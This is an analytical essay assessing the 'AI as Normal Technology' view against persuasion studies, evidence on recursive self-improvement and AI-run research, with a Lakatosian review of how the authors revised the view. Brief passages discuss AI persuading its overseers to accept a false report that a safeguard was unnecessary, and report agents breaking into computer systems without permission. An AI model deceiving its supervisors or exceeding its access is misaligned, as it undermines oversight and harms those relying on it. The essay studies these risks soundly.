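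The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

### Is giving away a pound against your interest?

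A donor does lose money, but the essay discussed almost the same case more than a year before these results. An earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, had tested whether AI could persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor called this a small cost and pointed out that people often donate voluntarily. They wrote that such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous.

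The new experiment involved a twentieth of that sum, so by their standard it doesn't meet the self-interest condition. They set the standard in advance, so they can reject this evidence without changing it. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call the donation low-stakes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, found sizable effects on actions such as signing petitions. The same reasoning applies to those actions, because people usually lose nothing by signing a petition.

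A broader claim, that AI can't persuade people better than trained humans can, would now be false, at least for text conversations between strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast hasn't been refuted because it covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. That condition also makes it hard to test, since no ethics board would let researchers persuade people to give up their savings, for example.

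The phrase "against their own self-interest" is also ambiguous. A fraud victim acts against her interest but thinks she is serving it. If fraud counts, AI needs only to make false claims believable, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. If it doesn't count, the forecast covers only people who know they will be worse off and agree anyway, which is rare and matters less for safety. It seems more useful to count fraud. Companies already hire people to try to trick their employees into revealing passwords, and researchers could compare AI with those professionals without seriously harming anybody.

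### Eight weeks of hidden argument

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation meant to change their minds, but most people who use a chatbot want help with something else. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly persuade people during ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

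Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate.

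Their result concerns exposure more than skill, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up. In open conversation, AI could persuade the same kind of people when it had their attention. But the effects of open persuasion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on whether people made a new gift.

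*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside studies, although political campaigns and intelligence agencies have had access to the technology. This fits the normal technology view's claim that a capability can exist for some time before it has large effects, but it doesn't support the narrower forecast that AI lacks the capability.

### What depends on these forecasts

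If AI beat trained people at forecasting elections, the argument of "AI as Normal Technology" would be weakened only to a limited extent, because better forecasts would not let a system skip a clinical trial or bypass a password. But they would give managers and officials a good reason to defer to AI about strategy.

Persuasion matters more, because people enforce many of the outside limits on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI is much more tractable if it isn't meaningfully more capable than people using AI, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". An engineer who supervises an AI system may read its long, quick, fact-filled messages all day, which is close to the setting in which AI beat the debaters. She might only have to believe a false report that a safeguard was unnecessary, which wouldn't require her to act against her own interest.

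The concern therefore now has some basis, and the argument that control is easy has lost some of its support. The core claim, that limits imposed from outside the system can hold, doesn't depend on this support alone. An organization can require two people to approve an action, or keep the person who holds the credentials from talking to the system. The debating experiment also suggests a simple precaution, since AI lost its entire advantage when it was limited to about 50 words per message and had to wait 90 seconds between messages. A company could impose the same limits on a system that reports to its safety staff, although the staff would then have to check the system's work with much less explanation from it.

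## Would AI that automates AI research break the framework?

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better successor. He called the likely result an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio connects this idea to what AI companies now call *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which AI improves AI in a loop with little or no human work. RSI is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's core claims because progress inside a laboratory might overcome the limits outside it.

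### Was the condition always there?

Narayanan and Kapoor have written about recursive self-improvement (RSI) several times, and their wording has changed. The September 2026 entry below comes from Narayanan's Substack note about Anthropic's chart of how much of its own work the company had automated.

| Date | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | "a gradual increase in the role of automation" is likelier than "a singular, discontinuous moment" | Knight First Amendment Institute |
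| September 2025 | Outside bottlenecks "cannot be overcome by improving their technical design", but "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved" | AI as Normal Technology |
| July 2026 | The framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through RSI | Narayanan |
| September 2026 | "Full RSI" is "where this balance of agency can break" | Narayanan |
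| November 2026 | "We take RSI seriously", and want to measure progress towards it | Kapoor and colleagues |

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was "nowhere close to RSI" (recursive self-improvement), but ten months later Narayanan called it "achievable in the lab" in his keynote.

Part of that change may come from a shift in what he meant by RSI. At one extreme, he said, a language model proposes many small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps whatever works. He called this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning an automatic search for the best settings, which older software already did. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide who contribute ideas to AI. Only something near the second extreme would threaten the framework, so anyone who defends the framework "unless and until" RSI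 arrives has to say which kind of RSI they mean.

Whether the condition is new depends on the core claim. Narayanan and Kapoor always made their reliance on past technologies conditional. They attached no such condition to their claim about outside limits, which they explicitly extended to self-improvement in 2025. In a footnote, they admitted that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, but this lowers their confidence without adding an exception to the claim.

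By July 2026, Narayanan was including the exception in his statement of a core claim, which made the claim conditional. A critic could say this rescues the claim from refutation. In the same talk, though, Narayanan said without conditions that there was "no world" in which something a company did in a laboratory would put everyone out of work.

The two remarks are consistent if RSI threatens human control more than it threatens the forecast of slow economic change. The September note supports this reading, because the concern it raises about full RSI is that people would lose oversight. Narayanan wrote there that such a closed loop was a more important and more tractable target for regulation than how much computing power a developer uses. This view is hard to reconcile with the claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, since the loop would run inside a laboratory before anybody deployed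 its product.

### From a delegated task to an intelligence explosion

Anthropic's chart had led people to speculate that an intelligence explosion was near. Narayanan answered with a chain of things that he thought they were confusing. He didn't define the terms, but in an AI laboratory they might mean:

1. *Task delegation*: a researcher gives an agent a job, such as fixing a failed training run, and checks the result.
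2. *Task automation*: the agent does that job reliably enough that nobody needs to check.
3. *Process automation*: AI also decides which jobs need doing and fits the results together.
4. *Faster progress*: models improve more in a year than they used to.
5. *Recursive self-improvement*: AI builds a better successor, which then does the same.
6. *Intelligence explosion*: each round brings a bigger or quicker improvement than the last, so that capability soon leaves people far behind.

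Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. Full autonomy, the highest level on Anthropic's chart, was still at 0 percent, and Narayanan thought even that level described only single tasks. He expects people to keep deciding what to do next, and he thinks this human bottleneck is good because it gives them regular chances to notice that something has gone wrong.

Narayanan had another reason to doubt that busier researchers mean faster progress. By most measures, individual scientists have been producing more while science as a whole has slowed down, which he and Kapoor call the production-progress paradox. AI could make this worse if researchers all consult the same few models and end up with similar ideas. This worry is reasonable but hard to test in time to be useful, since Narayanan says that true progress only becomes clear in retrospect.

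### Eight times the code, twice the progress

Laboratories have moved quickly along the early part of the chain. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its engineers were each merging about eight times as much code as in 2024, but acknowledged that it had not reached full recursive self-improvement. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores improved about twice as fast as before, and Salvaggio adds that METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help. On those figures, AI gave Anthropic roughly 0.8 years of extra progress per year, which is a large gain but much smaller than the eightfold increase in code merged per engineer.

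Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains how both figures could be right. Suppose that AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

In June 2026 people's review of code had become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the company itself called this a textbook example of the law. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, use the law to argue that even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts that suit AI would make progress only slightly faster if many hard bottlenecks remained. How slightly depends on p:

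| Share of the work that AI does 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

The table supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the present but weakens their 2025 forecast. If AI's share of the work rose steadily from 50 to 99 percent over several years, automation would be gradual, as they predicted, yet research would go from twice its old speed to fifty times. The AI Futures Project accepts that automation will be gradual and says its own model contains no discontinuities, but argues that continuous change can still be dangerously fast. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR similarly objected that Anthropic, in a risk assessment, had overlooked how much AI research might accelerate before it was fully automated.

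Gradual automation would therefore not show which side is right, because they disagree about how hard the last few percent will be to automate. Kapoor and Narayanan expect new bottlenecks to appear as old ones disappear, and they give two recent examples. Developers learned how much high-quality practice environments for AI would matter only after finding a use for them, and people began to worry about power supplies for data centres only when companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the buildings.

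### Why software engineers are still employed

Programmers were among the first to see AI take over the most visible part of their work. Narayanan recalls that in 2025 many people expected software engineers to become obsolete once AI could write nearly all their code. Many teams have since reached that point and still need engineers. These teams release software moderately faster, he says, but it is unclear whether users are better off, and some report worse code and burnout.

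Narayanan and Kapoor explained this in their 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers*, and Narayanan summarized it in his keynote by dividing the job into three layers. Engineers *decide* what to build by talking to customers and writing a specification. They *execute* by writing and debugging code. They *deliver*, which includes testing the software, connecting it to customers' systems, maintaining it and understanding it well enough to answer for it. AI mainly speeds up execution, which was only about a third of the work. By Amdahl's law, eliminating all the time spent on that third would make a team 1.5 times as fast, which fits the moderate gains Narayanan describes.

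The calculation assumes that the other layers stay the same size. Narayanan thinks they are growing, because teams that write more code have more to plan and check. He also thinks cheaper software will create more demand for it. Employment in the field grew by a factor of roughly 10,000 while one tool after another made programmers nearly ten times as productive. When he and Kapoor looked into layoffs that companies blamed on AI, they found every company was under financial pressure.

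The history of programming is good evidence that automating coding doesn't have to destroy the profession. It is weaker evidence about what happens if AI starts to decide and deliver, because no earlier tool could do either. A compiler, for example, turns a programmer's text into machine instructions but can't find out what the customer needs. If engineers start spending less time on specifications and testing, and the software doesn't get worse, that would be a sign that AI is moving into the layers that have protected their jobs.

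### Two papers written by agents

AI research has a similar division. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the part that involves deciding what to investigate and what the results mean. In most tests of automated research, an agent tries to improve a number, such as a model's training speed, and is scored automatically. Other projects submit AI-written papers to conferences for review, but reviewers are overworked and inconsistent, and a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

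Kirgis and colleagues instead used what they call a *shadow evaluation*. They gave an agent the main question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. The team behind each paper, which had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's work.

One paper was about the characters that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works with tables of data receives data unlike what it learned from. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of credit for using the model, a budget for computer chips and full web access.

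Both agents failed. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the original researchers gave the personas paper a 2 and the data paper a 1. The agents started with sensible ideas that resembled the researchers' early ones, then abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The data agent tried a few ways of detecting the change, and when they failed, it concluded that there was no signal to detect. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example.

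More time or money would probably not have helped the agents, since each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. Feedback didn't help much either. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later named, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and never threw out a weak approach to start again.

The engineering went much better than expected. The agents repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. They got past every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that ran them, which the researchers fixed. Nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents were also honest, giving up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

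Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when the data question was repeated with it, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues could not use Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. They also disclose that several core team members, including Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

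Kirgis and colleagues concede that faster AI progress may not require open-ended research. A laboratory might make substantial progress by having agents improve one measurable thing after another. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to make AI cheaper and faster but don't think it will lead to broad self-improvement. METR's estimate for Anthropic, where most of the gain came from help with code, shows that a company can double its pace while people still choose the direction, but it doesn't show how much further that method can go.

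### Speed limits on ideas, and what happened in mathematics

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also gave reasons why AI methods themselves might improve slowly, although they said their argument didn't depend on them. One reason was herding. AI researchers had neglected neural networks for decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that the field might be making the same kind of mistake again, since one design, the transformer, had dominated for most of a decade. They cited a study of more than a billion citations by Johan Chu and James Evans, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. A second reason was limited computing power, since neural networks had once had to wait for better chips. A third was the cost of experiments, especially those on people and organizations.

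Mathematics is a good test of these limits because it needs almost no experiments. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered million-dollar prizes. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, and on December 4 OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question about the possible shapes of space.

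Herding did not prevent these results, and some of them contradicted what most experts believed. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers need to solve a certain logic puzzle. Researchers had built many other results on that assumption. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the central algorithm without human input. The same month, OpenAI published a method for multiplying very large numbers in slightly fewer steps than most mathematicians had thought possible.

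An unfashionable idea in mathematics can win acceptance quickly because a computer can check the proof. New AI methods are harder to check. A researcher can test one cheaply on a small model, but may need an expensive training run to find out whether it still works on a large one. The two laboratories also worked on the same famous hypothesis in the same month, so AI may not have stopped researchers from crowding into the same problems.

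These results fit Narayanan's statement in July that AI was much better at tasks with checkable answers, since mathematical proofs are an extreme case of such tasks. But the results weaken another of his claims. He called creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task" and said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great moments of discovery, in which a person connects two apparently unrelated problems, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas, such as the puzzles left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

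Five months later, "nowhere close" no longer describes mathematics well. I think he was wrong to treat creative work and checkable work as separate categories. People can check a proof line by line even if finding it takes great creativity. If AI can learn to be creative wherever a computer can check its answers, it may also be able to find new training methods, at least those whose benefits can be measured in a small test.

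People sometimes dispute how much of the creativity came from AI. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. People had also posed all these problems long before. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI could solve major problems but argued that the real goal was understanding. Narayanan says much the same about science in general. Their point matters a great deal to mathematicians, but it does little to rule out RSI, because a company could profit from a better training method that nobody there understood.

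### Would self-improvement make outside limits irrelevant?

The AI Futures Project thinks these questions about bottlenecks will soon stop mattering, because a lab whose AI improved itself to superintelligence could use it to remove the remaining barriers, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

Its members also expect AI to need less real-world experience. They point out that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and ask how efficient a system would have to become to learn a great deal about society from those conversations alone.

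Narayanan mainly doubts that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. He treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate dimensions of progress, and says none implies any of the others. A model might redesign its own software to run ten times faster without becoming any more creative. He thinks economically transformative AI already exists, in the sense that today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades if companies and governments removed the barriers to using them.

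He also argues that superintelligence would still face outside limits. It could not skip clinical trials, and it could not predict the weather precisely a year ahead because weather is chaotic.

These are good examples of physical and mathematical limits. But the AI Futures Project's example concerned officials, and many of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are human decisions, such as licences, liability rules and company policies. An AI system can't persuade its way past a physical limit, but it might persuade a regulator to accept a shorter trial, or get into a computer system without permission, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The reply therefore supports the claim that medicine will take years to change much better than it supports the claim that people will stay in control. Narayanan has also weakened his own position on control, since he now says that full RSI could upset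 the balance between people and AI.

### Telling the two accounts apart

The pace of progress as AI takes over more of the research would be a useful early sign. Evaluators could repeat METR's estimate for Anthropic every year, with access to evidence that the company can't redact, and record the share of research that AI does without people. The AI Futures Project would expect a laboratory that now makes two years' progress in one year to make five soon, and then more. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the pace to level off repeatedly as the laboratory ran into new bottlenecks. Shadow evaluations would help explain the result by showing whether agents had learned to judge their own research or were only getting better at tasks with a clear score.

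Very fast progress in the laboratory would still not refute the core claim, which is about how fast AI can change the world outside. Suppose a company handed its whole research process to AI and made ten years' progress in one. If hospitals, courts and drug trials then carried on much as before for several years, the claim would have survived the hardest test anyone has proposed. If they changed radically within a year or two, even where no legislature had loosened its rules, the claim would have failed.

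Governments may never allow that test. Narayanan wants them to regulate the closed loop, and he quotes with approval OpenAI's statement that companies should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". If governments prevent it, both sides will be able to say that events never proved them wrong.

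## Have the authors refined the view or rescued it?

Since April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor have changed or qualified at least five things in their original essay. They have refined the view more than they have rescued it. Most of the changes clarify the 2025 text or add testable claims, though hardly anyone has tested them yet. The main exception is the condition about a future "discontinuity", which mostly shields the view from refutation.

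### Lakatos's three kinds of ad hoc change

A change to a theory is *ad hoc* if its only purpose is to get rid of a particular problem. Lakatos distinguished three kinds, which astronomy can illustrate:

- The change predicts nothing new. An astronomer could have declared that Newton's laws hold for every planet except Mercury. That removes the problem with Mercury's orbit but gives nobody anything to look for.
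- The change predicts something new, but no observation confirms it. Le Verrier's planet Vulcan is an example.
- The change makes predictions, perhaps even correct ones, but doesn't come from the programme's positive heuristic. Ernest Brown's tables of the Moon's motion, published in 1919, included a correction that he adopted because it fitted old observations. He could not derive it from the gravity of any known body.

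A revision can therefore be judged by whether it predicts something new, whether part of that prediction has been confirmed, and whether it follows from the programme's guiding idea, or positive heuristic. The Neptune hypothesis met all three tests. Narayanan and Kapoor never wrote down a positive heuristic, but their work suggests explaining AI's surprising effects by tracing the steps between the capability and the effect to find which step was slow or has stopped being slow.

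The earlier wording in this table comes from Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay, except for the first entry, which is how they later described their initial reaction.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording | Source of the later wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why adoption feels fast | "a cognitive bias" | "gradual deployment meant that users were somewhat buffered" | AI as Normal Technology, September 2025 |
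| Resilience | "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks" | "also has an important role in dealing with more diffuse risks" | AI as Normal Technology, September 2025 |
| Misuse | "both benefits and risks as arising primarily from AI deployment" | "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption" | Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026 |
| Self-improvement | The argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up" | The framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" | Narayanan, July 2026 |
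| Policy | Control "does not require drastic policy interventions" | Adapting "will require dramatic institutional change" | Kapoor and colleagues, November 2026 |

### Why AI adoption feels fast

Narayanan and Kapoor first blamed a cognitive bias for AI feeling different from the internet, but that bias would affect every technology equally, so it couldn't explain the difference. They withdrew the explanation in AI as Normal Technology, writing "We now realize that we were wrong", and compared AI with dial-up internet in the 1990s. Many people first used the internet at work or at a friend's house because a PC was too expensive, so they had some practice by the time they bought one. Connections were also slow and websites few, which let people learn gradually. A new AI capability reaches everybody at once, before they have had any such practice.

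The new explanation predicts that the feeling of speed depends much more on how suddenly a tool becomes available than on how much people use it. Workers whose employer introduces AI tools one at a time should feel less rushed than workers who get them all at once, even if both groups end up using AI for the same number of hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people decide against the vast majority of possible uses. Researchers could check this by asking workers to keep a diary.

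This revision follows from the guiding idea, because it identifies deployment as the step that stopped being slow. Narayanan and Kapoor cite no survey that tests the revision, so it still needs confirmation. AI has spread through American businesses at about the speed of the early internet, so speed alone wouldn't explain why AI feels faster, unless people have forgotten how hectic the 1990s were.

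### Resilience against slow harms

The change to resilience is almost purely a clarification. The 2025 essay already included protecting the free press and fair labour markets under "societal resilience", and it suggested taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. The guide only says that this should have been clearer. These proposals are advice, which a test based on new predictions can do little to assess.

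Extending resilience to slow harms strains the definition. Kapoor and Narayanan took it from Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who describe resilience as the capacity to go through shocks while keeping essentially the same function and structure. A cyberattack is a shock, and one can time a hospital's recovery from it, but the decline of local newspapers has no obvious start or moment of recovery. Unless somebody chooses a measure for each slow harm, such as the number of reporters covering the courts, "resilience" could come to mean any policy that does some good.

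### Short chains and long ones

"AI as Normal Technology" already implied a split between slow economic effects and fast misuse in 2025. Its example was *phishing*, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to steal passwords. The attacker might use AI to scan social media profiles, pick a target and write a convincing email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, so the model can't distinguish phishing from marketing, and the essay recommended defences such as email filters. That argument never depended on slow adoption. But a reader could easily have missed this because the essay also grouped benefits and risks together as consequences of deployment.

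In their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly distinguish phishing, which takes only a few steps, from a biological attack, which takes much longer because the attacker has to obtain materials, get access to specialized equipment and acquire practical skill. This distinction makes their view more testable, because it implies that AI should increase fraud and hacking well before it increases biological attacks.

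Attackers can use AI without the organizational changes that hospitals and schools must make to defend themselves. If "AI as Normal Technology" is right that organizations adapt slowly, attackers should gain an early advantage over these institutions and lose it later, if at all. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this when they warn that such institutions will be at real risk.

The break-ins of July 2026 support the split only weakly, because the agents came from a laboratory's test and no criminal was using them. Still, the revision makes the view easier to refute, so it refines the view rather than rescuing it. It also removes the reassurance that readers might have taken from slow diffusion.

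### An exception for discontinuities

The condition that Narayanan added in his 2026 keynote is more of a rescue. It makes an exception for a discontinuity "that leads to future impacts looking very different from past impacts". But the framework is largely a claim that AI's future impacts will resemble those of past technologies. If it makes an exception for every case in which they don't, it will be true whatever happens.

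Lakatos had called this manoeuvre *exception-barring* in *Proofs and Refutations*, his study of how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. A mathematician who finds a shape that violates a theorem restricts the theorem to other kinds of shapes. This can be reasonable if the mathematician can say beforehand which shapes the theorem covers. Narayanan gives recursive self-improvement as an example of a discontinuity, but he doesn't say how to recognize one except by its effects.

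Narayanan's opponents could not accept his exception for discontinuities as a shared test. The AI Futures Project, whose model contains no discontinuities, compares rapid progress to Mount Everest, which rises gradually from one millimetre to the next but which nobody would want to ski down. If its scenario came true, research would get faster every month without a sudden jump. Narayanan could then say that the exception applied, while the AI Futures Project could reply that no discontinuity had occurred and the framework had failed.

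On its own, the condition is Lakatos's first kind of ad hoc change. But Narayanan has also made a bold prediction about what will happen before any such break. In September 2026 he wrote that even automating 100 percent of tasks in most cognitive jobs would not cause a discontinuity, because people would still do the essential work that nobody can specify as a task. If AI took over every task that accountants can specify and most accounting firms then closed within two years, that prediction would have failed, and he could not blame recursive self-improvement unless it had happened first. He could make the condition itself acceptable if, before anyone knew the effects outside the laboratory, he defined a discontinuity by events inside it, such as a measured jump in the pace of research.

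### From nothing drastic to dramatic change

The two statements about policy have different subjects, though they sound contradictory. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were discussing what it takes to keep control of AI, and by "drastic" they mainly meant measures such as restricting who may have powerful models. In 2026 Kapoor and colleagues were discussing what it takes to adapt to AI. The 2025 essay had also said that spreading a disruptive technology might require new laws and new kinds of organization.

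They nonetheless want more change than they once did. Kapoor and Narayanan first praised two modest reforms, an American law of 2000 that made electronic signatures valid and rules of 2016 that clarified who could fly small drones and led to a rapid rise in registrations. Five months later, in AI as Normal Technology, they warned of "painful choices" and gave the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. By November 2026 the change had to be "dramatic" and also had to come with resilience, which by the 2025 definition means keeping essentially the same structure. The two are compatible only if institutions change how they work while continuing to do the same job, as a court would if it settled disputes by a new procedure.

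Their new emphasis on institutions can be tested. The 2025 essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries differ greatly in how well they spread innovations and that this strongly affects their power and growth. If institutions matter more than capabilities, a country that reforms its licensing rules and trains its workers should gain more from AI than a country with better models and unreformed institutions. Economists would probably need a decade or more to find out whether it does.

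The revision also lets defenders of the view excuse any loss of control over AI systems by saying that institutions had not changed dramatically enough. They could not have said that in 2025, when the view was that control would not require anything drastic. Kapoor and colleagues don't say whether "adapting" to AI includes keeping control of it. If it does, they have withdrawn one of the essay's central claims without saying so. Otherwise the claim still stands, and the summer's break-ins are at least some evidence against it.

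### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher who was a friend and critic of Lakatos, doubted that anyone could use such verdicts. In the same 1970 volume as Lakatos's paper, he argued that if scientists may wait for a degenerating programme to recover, they may always wait a little longer, so the standards forbid nothing unless they include a time limit.

Lakatos refused to set a time limit for abandoning a degenerating research programme. He said a person may rationally stay with one but must not deny "its poor public record". His tests then become rules for keeping that record honestly, and people can decide for themselves when to quit. Narayanan and Kapoor do fairly well by that standard, since they admitted their error about cognitive bias and, later, that they had trusted AI companies too much. They do less well at making forecasts that could count against them, because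 a forecast of "decades" without probabilities will not look bad for a long time.

It is also harder to prove that Narayanan and Kapoor have rescued the view because it is so new. If a theory's hard core forms gradually, as Lakatos thought, the discontinuity condition may be part of working out what the core is. An exception stated in their planned book would count as part of the theory, but one added after a failed forecast would look much more like a rescue.

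A deeper difficulty is that the two sides may lack a common test. Feyerabend and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn both argued that rival theories can be *incommensurable*, meaning that their supporters use the same words in different senses and have no neutral way to compare the theories. A good example is the exchange with Scott Alexander about whether biology or tools limit human forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that after reading his reply several times, they still found it hard to tell where they disagreed with him.

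Both sides can accept the same count of work hours that involve AI, or the same scores from a forecasting tournament. They can't agree as easily on whether a system is "superintelligent" or an event was a "discontinuity", so a verdict that depends on those words will convince only one side.

### The dates in AI 2027

The *AI 2027* group has revised its view too, mostly by changing dates. By November 2025 its members' median dates for strong AGI ran from 2030 to 2035, later than in the scenario. The comparison is inexact because a scenario describes one plausible path, and its dates need not be its authors' medians. A later date is still a new prediction, so the change isn't ad hoc in the first sense. It also leaves intact the group's guiding idea that automated research speeds up further research. If the group kept postponing the dates as they approached, the revisions would come to resemble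 Le Verrier's new orbits for Vulcan. For now the group can point to a partial confirmation in METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to a comparable success in the continued employment of software engineers. The AI Futures Project's range of 2 to 10 years for the start of self-improvement allows for a long delay, but it has an upper limit, unlike a forecast of "decades".

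### Right direction, wrong speed?

In November 2026, the philosopher Dan Williams proposed in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* a way to accept part of each view. He divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best people at virtually every cognitive task, and that those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale, so a person can accept the direction but doubt the speed and scale.

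Williams calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism" and counts Narayanan among those who share it. Responsible sceptics don't predict that progress is about to stop or assume that machines can't reproduce human abilities. He thinks people who made such predictions have a poor record. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. The length of the software tasks that leading systems complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. He remains sceptical partly because changes as large and sudden as those predicted for AI hardly ever happen, so predictions of them need unusually strong evidence.

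But Williams thinks no sceptical argument is decisive, so governments have to allow for the possibility that the "crazy" people are right. Williams also thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and transformation more gradual than proponents expect.

This describes Narayanan and Kapoor only in part. They accept that AI will transform society, and Narayanan considers some form of recursive self-improvement achievable. But they reject the idea of superintelligence, so they object to the direction itself. Williams also cites Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario as a forecast that has held up surprisingly well, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor credit only its predictions about the technology. The case for the direction is therefore stronger on AI's capabilities than on how society will use them.

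Separating direction from speed protects the superintelligence view from refutation, as Lakatos would have noticed, because without a date the claim that AI is heading towards self-improvement can survive any delay. The discontinuity condition protects the normal technology view in much the same way. But if capabilities keep increasing indefinitely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, slow progress only postpones the arrival of a system capable enough to test the outside limits severely. Anyone who accepts the direction therefore has to consider whether those limits would still hold in 2060, and Narayanan and Kapoor decline to look that far ahead.

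### Are middle positions incoherent?

Narayanan and Kapoor warned in *AI as Normal Technology* that mixing their view with *AI 2027* risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Some mixtures are inconsistent, such as believing both that AI will soon be able to talk any regulator into anything and that medicine will change slowly because regulators will insist on long trials. But Williams can, without contradiction, expect AI to follow roughly the path that the superintelligence view describes, only more slowly and less completely.

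A person can also take a middle position by being unsure. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini argues for "wide margins of error". He writes that he is the naysayer among San Francisco alignment researchers and the crazy one among ordinary programmers. He also organized the two camps' joint statement. Someone can give each view a serious chance of being right without combining them, just as a doctor can take two diagnoses seriously without believing that the patient has a bit of each disease.

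Policy is harder, because a government has to act before it knows which view is right. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that compromise was "unlikely to work", since some measures that help if one view is right do harm if the other is. For example, freely downloadable models help defenders and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but they could be disastrous if one became an uncontrollable superintelligence.

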